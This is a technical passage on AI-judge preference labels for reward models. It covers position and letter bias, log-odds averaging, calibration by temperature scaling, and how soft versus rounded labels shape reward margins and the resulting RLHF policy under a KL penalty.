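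| Probability of X when first | Probability of X when second | Plain average | Its margin | Log-odds average | Its margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the fourth row the judge rates the responses as equally good, and in the last it mostly picks whichever response comes first. Both rows get a label of 0.5, so the preference model can't distinguish the two cases. The first three rows also have the same plain average, though the judge behaves very differently in each.

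Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how much signal plain averaging loses. They assume that a judge's log-odds are the sum of a part that depends on quality and a constant bonus $\beta$ for the first position. The log-odds for X are then $m + \beta$ when X is first and $m - \beta$ when it is second, where $m$ is the margin without position bias. Averaging the log-odds cancels the bonus and recovers $m$ exactly. Averaging the probabilities gives a smaller margin, and for responses close in quality it is roughly

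$$m\,(1 - D^2), \qquad D = \tanh(\beta/2)$$

$D$ is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. A judge that picks the first one 90 percent of the time has $D = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so only 36 percent of the margin remains. In the second row of the table, $D$ is 0.64 and the formula gives 59 percent, close to the actual 60. Clear cases lose a smaller share of their margin. With the bonus from that row, a true margin of 4 shrinks to 3.16, which is 79 percent of its original size.

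Showing each pair once in a random order doesn't avoid the loss, because the average label over many similar pairs is the same. This probably applies to Constitutional AI, since both responses came from the same policy and nothing tied the better one to a particular letter. A position bias would have added noise and weakened the harmlessness margins without favouring either kind of response.

The log-odds average can let one overconfident reading dominate. If one order gives 0.999 and the other 0.3, the log-odds average is 0.95, while the plain average is 0.65. The log-odds average also assumes the bonus is the same for every pair. Evidence for the correction comes from ranking models, where including a position term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14 to 23 percent on four datasets. Liu and colleagues didn't train a preference model on corrected labels. *DIAL* (2026) similarly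 estimates each judge's order effect and computes preference probabilities with that effect removed.

Swapping also shows which labels to distrust. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that return probabilities and found that the verdicts reversed by irrelevant changes to the prompt, including swaps, were mostly close calls. Across most of their tests, 30 percent of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3 percent of those above 0.9. A swap, like rewording, can also shift the probability without changing the verdict. For a typical model, shifts of more than 0.10 that left the verdict unchanged were about as common as changed verdicts.

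### Preferences for option letters

A judge's preference for the first response could also be a preference for the letter A. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguished these preferences in 20 language models. The models first answered 1,000 exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four letters. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D only 15.8 percent. Its accuracy rose from 53.1 to 68.2 percent when every correct answer was under A, and fell to 41.2 percent when every correct answer was under D.

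They then changed the letters and positions independently. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's imbalance. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option cut the imbalance from 5.5 to 1.0, measured as the spread in accuracy between options. The letters were therefore the main cause in that model, though other models still had a sizeable position preference. Using numbers or lower-case letters instead didn't help much, and neither did telling the model that the options were in random order. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so it isn't a good general solution.

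A developer who averages both orders doesn't need to separate the two causes, as long as the letters stay in place and only the responses move. Each response then appears once in first position as A and once in second position as B. If the letters moved with the responses, the response labeled A would keep that label both times, along with any advantage the letter brings.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a method, PriDe, that avoids asking every question twice. They assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior preference for that letter times the probability the model would give the option without that preference. With two options, the prior adds a constant to the log-odds, the same structure that Liu and colleagues use. PriDe estimates the prior by reordering the options on a small sample, such as 5 percent of the questions, and divides it out of the probabilities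 for the rest. If the prior for A were 0.82, a single reading of 0.9 for A would become 0.66, the same as the log-odds average in the earlier example.

### When log-probabilities are unavailable

All of this requires access to the log-probabilities. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights has them, but companies that sell access to their models increasingly withhold them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, users can request log-probabilities only with the reasoning effort set to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore can't provide log-probabilities.

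Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs, and this is intended, according to a reply on Google's developer forum to J_Kvt's post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

Some models may also give only partial access to log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users report that some GPT-5 models returned the log-probability of the token they wrote but produced an error when asked for the alternatives. If the judge writes A with a probability of 0.97, that number is enough to estimate the label, because B can have at most 0.03. If it writes A with a probability of 0.41, B could have anywhere from 0 to 0.59, so the label could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.

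One substitute is to ask the same question many times and use the share of verdicts for A, as in Yagubyan's repeated trials. With 20 repetitions and a true share of 0.7, the standard error is 0.10, so the label could easily be 0.6 or 0.8. With five repetitions and the same true share, all five verdicts favor A about 17 percent of the time. The label is then 1, which implies an infinite margin. Adding one imaginary verdict for each side avoids this and makes the label 6/7, or 0.86.

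The result also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Temperature divides the log-odds, so the example label of 0.67 becomes 0.80 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1 at a temperature of 0. The share of verdicts estimates the original token probability only at a temperature of 1. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges repeated more than 95 percent of their verdicts at a temperature of 0 but as few as 70 percent at 1.

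Recent judges are so consistent that counting repeated verdicts often gives a nearly hard label. The five 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated 91 to 98 percent of their verdicts on a set of real user questions, but agreed with the reference label only 72 to 80 percent of the time. Repetition measures how much a judge's answer varies, and a judge can make the same mistake every time. Repetition also doesn't reveal position bias. Two of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study were almost perfectly repeatable but had position biases above 10 points. Half of the repetitions should therefore present the two responses in reversed order.

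A developer can also ask the model to state a probability, with a question such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that response A is better?" This takes one query and works with any model that writes text. The question can specify the quantity the developer wants, such as the percentage of readers who would prefer A. But the model generates the number as text, and it may not match how often the model would choose A or how often that choice would be right.

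In 2026 several companies began offering *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most are fine-tuned language models. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight and found that a typical one cost about a thirty-seventh as much per judgment as a typical 2026 language model judge. All eight had a position bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. Swapping the responses changed up to 24 more verdicts per 100 than chance would. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from the fine-tuning, the format of the request, the lack of an explanation or the way the model returns its verdict. Averaging over both orders removed the directional bias but doubled the cost. It changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

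## Whether the probabilities are calibrated

Averaging over both orders stops a response's position from tilting the label, but the label can still be much too confident. In the basic version of constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used the feedback model's normalized probabilities as they were. They expected them to be "fairly well-calibrated" because the feedback model was answering a multiple-choice question. The argument runs as follows:

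1. Language models give calibrated probabilities when they answer multiple-choice questions with lettered options.
2. Choosing between responses (A) and (B) is a question of that kind.
3. So the normalized probabilities of (A) and (B) are calibrated labels.

### Lettered exam questions

The evidence for the first premise comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who worked at the same company. They tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several large collections of multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that the largest models assigned to their answers closely matched how often those answers were right. This held even for logic puzzles that the models found difficult, and for questions written to invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

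Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. To be well calibrated, the model had to see all the options before answering, and it had to answer with a letter. Calibration was poorer when the model had to write out the answer in full. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both right, so the probability would be divided between them, whereas a letter has no paraphrases. The prompt in constitutional AI has the favourable format, including the worked examples.

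Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse. The models avoided that option even after 20 worked examples, much as judges rarely choose a tie when a prompt offers one. Constitutional AI offers only two concrete options, so it doesn't have this problem either.

However, they also found that when a model had to say whether its own answer was true, its probabilities were poorly calibrated without worked examples and typically lay close to 50 percent. Models were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were their own than when they came from smaller models. In constitutional AI, a pretrained model compares responses written by a policy that began as a pretrained model from the same company, so the comparison may be closer to judging its own answers than to taking an exam.

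### Models trained with human feedback

Pretraining encourages calibration because it penalizes the model by the negative log-probability of the token that came next. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Reinforcement learning lacks this incentive, because if answering A earns even slightly more reward than answering B, the policy with the highest reward always answers A.

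In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of a policy trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but dividing its log-odds by 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that this adjustment can't fix.

The repair is called *temperature scaling*. It uses the same operation as the sampling temperature, but its purpose is to correct the label. For two options with log-probabilities $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the corrected label is

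$$q_A^{(T)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{T}\right)$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every label towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away. Because the target margin is $\ell_A - \ell_B$, the correction simply divides every margin by $T$. With the value of 2.5 it has these effects:

| Original label | Original margin | Corrected label | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
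| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.94 | 2.76 |

To choose $T$, a developer needs some pairs with known answers. Let $y_i$ be 1 if response A is better in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the $T$ that minimizes

$$-\sum_i \Bigl[\, y_i \ln q_i^{(T)} + (1-y_i)\ln\bigl(1-q_i^{(T)}\bigr) \Bigr]$$

which is the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses. For the labeler from the first section that gives 0.99 to every verdict and is right 80 percent of the time, the best value is about 3.3, which turns every 0.99 into 0.80.

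A single temperature never changes a verdict or the order of the labels, so it can't make a judge more accurate. It also shrinks a position bonus and a real difference in quality by the same factor. Two pairs with the same original label therefore get the same new label, even if one 0.99 comes from a real difference in quality and the other from position bias.

The basic version of constitutional AI used a pretrained feedback model, which avoided the damage RLHF does to calibration. The variant with written reasoning used an RLHF model, as do most people who now ask a chat model to compare responses. Unless they correct the model's probabilities, the 2022 argument fails for them because its first premise is that the probabilities are calibrated.

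### The calibration plot in constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues also plotted the calibration of their 52-billion-parameter feedback model's labels on their own test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and described the log-probabilities as "reasonably well-calibrated". This is the most direct evidence that calibration on exam questions carries over to choosing between responses.

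The evidence is thin, though. It consists of a chart with no error figure, and the test set is small. If the chart covers the 217 harder pairs and has ten equal bins, each bin contains about 22 pairs, and the observed frequency in a bin has a standard error of up to 0.11. A label of 0.8 that was right only 70 percent of the time could easily go unnoticed. If the chart also pools both options, as the charts by Kadavath and colleagues do, it partly hides any preference the judge has for one letter, because overrated (A)s and underrated (B)s cancel out.

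The test pairs also differ from the training pairs. Researchers at Anthropic wrote the test conversations and ranked the responses, so each pair has an intended answer. Each training pair consists of two samples from the same policy, and many of these pairs must be close calls or differ in ways that no one planned. Calibration on the test pairs therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on the training pairs.

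Bai and colleagues also found that when the judge wrote no reasoning, soft labels led to much better results than hard labels. They suspect that good calibration is the reason. This is only weak evidence that the probabilities are calibrated, because soft labels could beat hard ones even if they were fairly miscalibrated.

### A pair that splits raters 60 to 40

An exam comes with an answer key, but people disagree about many pairs of responses.

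Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer response A and 40 percent prefer B. "A is better" could mean that most raters prefer A, which is certain here, so the ideal label is 1. It could also mean that a randomly chosen rater prefers A, and then the ideal label is 0.6. Now take 100 pairs that all split 60 to 40, and two judges that pick the majority's favourite every time:

| Confidence in every verdict | Target margin | Calibration error against the majority verdict | Calibration error against a random rater |
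|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 |

Each judge is almost perfectly calibrated by one standard and badly miscalibrated by the other. No temperature can satisfy both, so a developer has to choose a standard before fitting one. The second standard is the natural target for a Bradley-Terry preference model, so fitting the temperature to majority verdicts instead makes the margins too large.

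One vote per pair, from a randomly chosen rater, is enough to check whether a judge's labels are calibrated on average to the spread of opinion. If they are, responses labeled 0.6 should win the vote 60 percent of the time. But a judge could pass this check and still be wrong about every pair. For example, it could assign 0.6 to the first response in every pair when 90 percent of raters prefer that response in half the pairs and 30 percent prefer it in the other half. Checking the judge on individual pairs requires several votes for each.

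The 2022 argument doesn't specify which standard applies. The plot in Constitutional AI compares the labels with answers that Anthropic's researchers chose, which is closer to using the majority verdict of a very small group.

A one-parameter correction can work well when calibration is measured against human votes. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) had judges score both responses, averaged the score gap over both presentation orders, and converted it into a probability using a logistic curve with a single fitted slope, which plays the same role as $1/T$. On pairs where both the person and the judge picked a winner, the probabilities were roughly calibrated for most combinations of judge and dataset, but the slope had to be refitted for each combination.

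### Training judges on the spread of opinion

In 2025, two groups trained judges to predict how opinion divides instead of naming the winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, worked with two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The judge writes a probability $p$ that B is better, and one vote $y$ then determines its reward, $1-(p-y)^2$. This is one minus the Brier score for a single prediction. If $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer B, the expected penalty is

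$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-y)^2\bigr] = (p-p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = p^*$. For a pair with a 60-to-40 split, a prediction of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.24, while a prediction of 1 has an average loss of 0.40. One vote per pair is therefore enough for training, even though a single vote doesn't show the split.

Li and colleagues trained on 50,000 pairs with one vote each and tested on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. The table shows the mean squared distance from the observed split, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

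| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model states a probability, without reasoning | 0.126 (0.118) | 0.182 (0.185) |
| Share of ten repeated verdicts | 0.125 (0.140) | 0.192 (0.217) |
| Token probabilities of A and B | 0.116 (0.129) | 0.178 (0.210) |
| Token probabilities with a fitted temperature | 0.084 (0.083) | 0.117 (0.153) |
| Judge trained with the reward above | 0.076 (0.088) | 0.089 (0.102) |

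Training matched the split most closely, but a fitted temperature achieved about four fifths of training's improvement for Gemma and two thirds for Qwen. For Gemma, the fitted temperature also gave a slightly lower calibration error than training. Training also raised agreement with the majority, which a temperature can't do, from 81 to 87 percent for Gemma and from 74 to 86 percent for Qwen.

The votes in this experiment came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing a randomly chosen persona each time, not from people. The results show that a judge can learn the spread of votes in a simulated population, but real disagreement may be harder to predict.

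Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, used human annotations. They measured the gap between the human distribution $p$ and the judge's distribution $q$ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two match. A judge that gives 0.99 to A on a 60-to-40 pair has a divergence of 1.18, and one that gives 0.999 has 2.09. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons in which people could choose A, B or a tie, the untrained models did poorly:

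| Judge | Divergence from human votes | Agreement with the most common vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 2.48 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 3.36 | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the most common vote | 0.83 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the distribution | 0.68 | 63.6% |

Agreement barely changed while the divergence fell by four fifths, so the original problem was mostly the judge's confidence, not which response it chose. Most of the improvement came from training on the most common vote, even though that uses only hard labels. One likely reason is that some MT-Bench pairs had only one rater, so the human "distribution" for those pairs is itself a hard label. Training on the distribution had a much larger advantage on two sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with five annotators. It gave divergences of 0.31 and 0.23, compared with 0.72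 and 0.74 after training on the most common answer.

### Overconfidence in recent judges

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In each pair, one response is correct and the other contains a subtle error. They measured each judge's confidence by asking for a score from 0 to 100, by counting its verdicts over ten repetitions and, for eight of the models, by reading the token probabilities of the verdict. Some of their results are below, with expected calibration errors in percentage points.

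| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | Error of stated confidence | Error of repeated verdicts | Error of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 32.7 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

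GPT-4.1's accuracy of 63 percent and calibration error of 34.5 points imply that its token probabilities gave an average confidence of about 98 percent. If its confidence were the same on every pair, correcting it would take a temperature of about 7, far above the 2.5 that worked in 2022. Some of this overconfidence is due to the test, because subtle errors mislead a judge without lowering its confidence. On easier pairs, the same confidence would be closer to the judge's accuracy.

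The lower rows should be read with caution because some judges scored below the 50 percent that guessing gives on a two-way choice. Llama 3.3 scored 42 percent, and Mistral Nemo, the weakest judge, scored 20 percent. Tian and colleagues don't explain these scores. If they counted unusable or contradictory answers as errors, that would have lowered the accuracy scores and inflated the calibration errors.

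Stated probabilities had a lower error than token probabilities for six of the eight models. The exceptions were DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and Mistral Nemo. Other studies also mostly favour stated confidence for chat models. In a pairwise test, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found an average error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes similar results for models trained with RLHF. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, however, the stated probabilities had a lower calibration error but were slightly further from the actual split of votes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same model can be well calibrated in one kind of confidence and poorly calibrated in another.

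If chat training causes much of the overconfidence, the pretrained models might still make good judges. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this ability in two small pretrained models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Each model answered a prompt and then predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would give its answer for five qualities, such as correctness and coherence. Before any special training, Qwen's predictions were typically off by a little under 2 points. GPT-5.4's score was among the five digits Qwen considered most likely 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for five digits picked at random. Training on 160 examples raised Qwen's rate to 88 percent and cut its typical error to about 1.3 points.

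Zhang and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement with another judge's scores. They didn't compare probabilities with frequencies or use human labels, so their result doesn't show whether a label of 0.8 is right 80 percent of the time. The 50 percent baseline is also easy to beat, because most of GPT-5.4's scores were in the middle of the scale, and a model could do well by favouring the middle digits. The untrained model did predict middling scores better than extreme ones. Still, the study gives some support to using pretrained feedback models, since both models could partly predict a judge's scores without any chat training.

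### Whether a correction carries over

A developer who wants to recalibrate harmlessness labels needs labelled pairs about harm, unless a temperature fitted on other questions also works. The single temperature of 2.5 that worked for three evaluations in 2022 suggests that it might. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab's *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested this on a larger scale. Its 13 judges stated the probability that a single answer was correct, in eight domains including mathematics, summarization and code. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another, 1,176 times in total.

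They compared temperature scaling with *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds a second. The table covers the 448 transfers in the main experiment, which used eight small judges. A transfer counts as harmful if the correction worsened the Brier score.

| Correction | Source of the labels | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
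| Temperature | All other domains together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

A temperature fitted on another domain usually helped, and fitting it on 16 labels from the target domain helped slightly more. Platt scaling did worse because it fits an added constant as well as a multiplier, and both can be wrong. The constant reflects the share of correct answers in the old domain, which differs from one domain to the next. In a fifth of the fits, the multiplier was so close to zero that every answer got nearly the same probability. Pairs judged in both orders don't need the constant, because swapping A and B must turn a label of $q$ into $1-q$, and temperature scaling already ensures this.

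The best correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, but a judge that assigns 0.5 to every comparison would score 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore came from making highly overconfident probabilities less extreme, and the corrected probabilities were only slightly more informative than a constant 0.5.

A correction fitted in another domain may help better judges less and harm them more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, had a Brier score of 0.232 without any correction (lower is better). Platt scaling fitted in another domain raised the score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it with 16 labels from the new domain lowered the score by the same amount. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one model and 40 answers per domain.

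A developer also can't tell from unlabelled data whether a correction still holds. Suppose a judge gives the same score to every answer in a new domain. A quarter of those answers might be correct, or three quarters might be. The unlabelled data would be identical in both cases, so any probability the developer chooses will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Comparing the judge's accuracy in the original and new domains doesn't show whether the correction holds either, because accuracy can stay the same while high scores stop being associated with correct answers. In the experiments, the difference in accuracy was only a weak and uncertain predictor of whether a transferred correction would help.

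Afrin and Shihab note that pairwise preferences need their own calibration targets, so their harm rates may not apply to labels like those in constitutional AI. Calibrating those labels would still require human labels, which conflicts with constitutional AI's aim of using none for harm. A few dozen human votes on pairs of responses written by the policy would be a small exception to that aim, but the developer would also have to decide whose votes to count.

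## What a soft label teaches the preference model

### The loss and the best margin

The preference model learns from its labels in the same way whether or not they are calibrated. Training adjusts its scores until the reward margin fits the label. For a label $q$ and a margin $m = r_A - r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability of $\sigma(m)$ that A is better, and the usual loss is the *cross-entropy* between the label and the prediction:

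$$L_q(m) = -q\ln\sigma(m) - (1-q)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)$$

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the slope of the loss simplifies to the predicted probability minus the label:

$$\frac{dL_q}{dm} = -q\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr) + (1-q)\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - q$$

Training therefore raises the margin when the prediction is below the label and lowers it when the prediction is above. The slope is zero only where $\sigma(m) = q$, which gives the best margin:

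$$m^* = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The table shows this margin for several labels. The last two columns give the push $q - \sigma(m)$ on a pair whose margin is currently 0 or 3.

| Label for A | Best margin | Push at margin 0 | Push at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.45 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | +0.49 | +0.04 |
| 1 (hard) | none | +0.50 | +0.05 |

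With a hard label, no finite margin $m$ minimizes the loss. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, because $\sigma(m)$ is below 1 for every finite $m$. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that this makes training prone to overfitting. The final margin then depends on when training stops and whether other pairs hold it down, rather than on how much better A is.

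The loss also penalizes errors in the margin much more for close calls than for clear ones. If the margin is 1.6 below its best value, the loss rises by 0.31 for a label of 0.6 but by only 0.02 for a label of 0.99. A preference model that can't fit every label exactly will therefore fit the close calls first.

### Sampled and rounded hard labels

The loss is linear in the label:

$$L_q(m) = q\,L_1(m) + (1-q)\,L_0(m)$$

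Suppose a developer replaces each soft label $q$ with a random draw that gives 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is still $L_q(m)$ at every margin $m$, so the margin that minimizes it is unchanged. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that any two labelling schemes with the same average label for each pair have the same expected loss.

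Rounding to the likelier winner changes the average label, and so changes the optimum. Take 100 similar pairs for which the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6:

| Labelling method | Labels | Best common margin |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.6 for every pair | 0.41 |
| Sampled | 1 for about 60 pairs, 0 for about 40 | about 0.41 |
| Rounded | 1 for every pair | none |

People call both sampled and rounded labels "hard", but the preference model learns different things from each. Human votes resemble sampled labels because each vote comes from one rater in a population that disagrees, so hard labels from people can still produce moderate margins, as they did in Anthropic's earlier helpfulness data. Rounding a feedback model's verdicts removes this disagreement. If the model rates A slightly better in a hundred similar pairs, rounding records A as the winner in all of them.

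Rounding does less damage on real pairs because they vary. Suppose the preference model can't distinguish between pairs in a group whose soft labels are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8. Their average is 0.6, so the best margin is 0.41. Three quarters of the labels are above 0.5, so rounding raises the average to 0.75 and the best margin to 1.10, which is finite but almost three times too large.

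Sampling keeps the right average but adds noise, and a large preference model that sees the same pairs repeatedly may memorise the noise. Liu, Pan and colleagues measured the effect of sampling. They used a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model as a teacher to assign a probability to each pair in a public dataset. They trained small reward models on these probabilities, on randomly drawn zeros and ones, or on three or five levels drawn so that the average stayed the same. The table shows how often the small models picked the better response on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate set of test pairs.

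| Training label | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Sampled 0 or 1 | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On the original dataset, the differences are within the noise of the five training runs. On RewardBench, soft labels score about 5 points higher than sampled ones, and allowing a tie recovers most of that gain. The teacher led the RewardBench ranking at the time, so its probabilities were unusually informative for this test. A weaker teacher might give a smaller gain. Soft labels also don't correct a teacher's bias, because they reproduce its average error exactly.

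A second experiment shows how large margins can grow when no pairs are labelled as ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share labelled as ties. Without any ties, the Gemma model picked the better response in 94 percent of pairs from the same dataset, but its average loss against the teacher's probabilities was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every pair a margin of zero. The loss on a pair can exceed the size of its margin by at most 0.69, so the margins must have averaged at least 5.8 in size. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 with no drop in accuracy. When all of them were ties, accuracy was no better than chance.

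### From the margin to the policy

Reinforcement learning raises the policy's expected reward but charges a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. For one prompt, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over all possible responses. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. This means that $r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ has the same value for every response. Setting the values for A and B equal gives

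$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{m/\beta}$$

The optimal policy thus multiplies the starting odds between A and B by $e^{m/\beta}$. If the preference model fits its label, $e^m$ equals $q/(1-q)$, so the multiplier is the label's odds raised to the power $1/\beta$.

| Label for A | Margin | Odds multiplier, β = 1 | Odds multiplier, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
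| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 | about 1 million |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 19 | about 6 trillion |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |

If the starting policy is equally likely to write A and B, a label of 0.6 with $\beta = 0.1$ trains the policy to write A 98 percent of the time. The policy reproduces the 60-to-40 split only if $\beta$ is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a label of 0.8 already makes the choice nearly certain, so raising it to 0.99 changes little when the policy might plausibly write either response.

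The larger margins matter for responses that the starting policy would almost never write. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.39 can offset a response being a million times less likely under that policy, and a margin of 4.60 can offset far more. Overconfident labels therefore weaken the penalty that keeps the policy close to the kinds of text the preference model was trained on.

These multipliers describe the theoretical optimum, and real training usually stops well before reaching it. They also apply to whole responses, so a factor of a million spread evenly over 200 tokens raises the odds at each token by only about 7 percent.

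### When the scale of the reward matters

The optimal policy depends on the margin $m$ and on $\beta$ only through the ratio $m/\beta$. If overconfident labels make every margin three times too large, a developer who also triples $\beta$ gets the same policy as with correct margins. A developer who tries several values of $\beta$ and keeps the best one can therefore undo a uniform exaggeration without noticing it. Standardizing the rewards before reinforcement learning, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, undoes it automatically. In both cases, a temperature correction to the labels would change the policy little, because it divides all the target margins by the same number.

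Hard labels push close calls as hard as clear ones. With soft labels of 0.6 and 0.95, the second margin should be about seven times the first, but rounding the labels gives both pairs the same target. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defends the wide score gaps that hard labels produce, arguing that steep rewards help reinforcement learning. A developer can also make the reward steeper by lowering $\beta$, but no choice of $\beta$ restores the difference between close and clear calls once the labels are rounded.

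Standardizing rewards separately for each prompt can also erase this difference. If the policy writes two responses to a prompt, their standardized rewards are +1 and −1, whether the original margin was 0.41 or 4.60.

Scale also matters when one preference model learns helpfulness from people and harmlessness from an AI, as in constitutional AI. Suppose response A is more helpful and response B is less harmful. People prefer the more helpful response in 80 percent of such cases, which adds 1.39 to A's score. The table shows which response wins overall if the two contributions add up.

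| AI label for the less harmful response | Contribution to B | B's score minus A's | Response with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.98 | A |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0 | neither |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | +3.21 | B |

Changing $\beta$ changes how strongly the policy favours the winner, but not which response wins. The feedback model's confidence therefore determines how much harmlessness counts relative to helpfulness. A temperature correction would cancel out if all the labels came from a single source, but with more than one source it can reverse which response is preferred.

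### Soft and hard labels with a separate preference model

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels did much better than hard ones when the judge wrote no reasoning, but they give no figures. They list soft labels among strategies that seemed, qualitatively, to give better and more diverse responses. They credit the labels' good calibration, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

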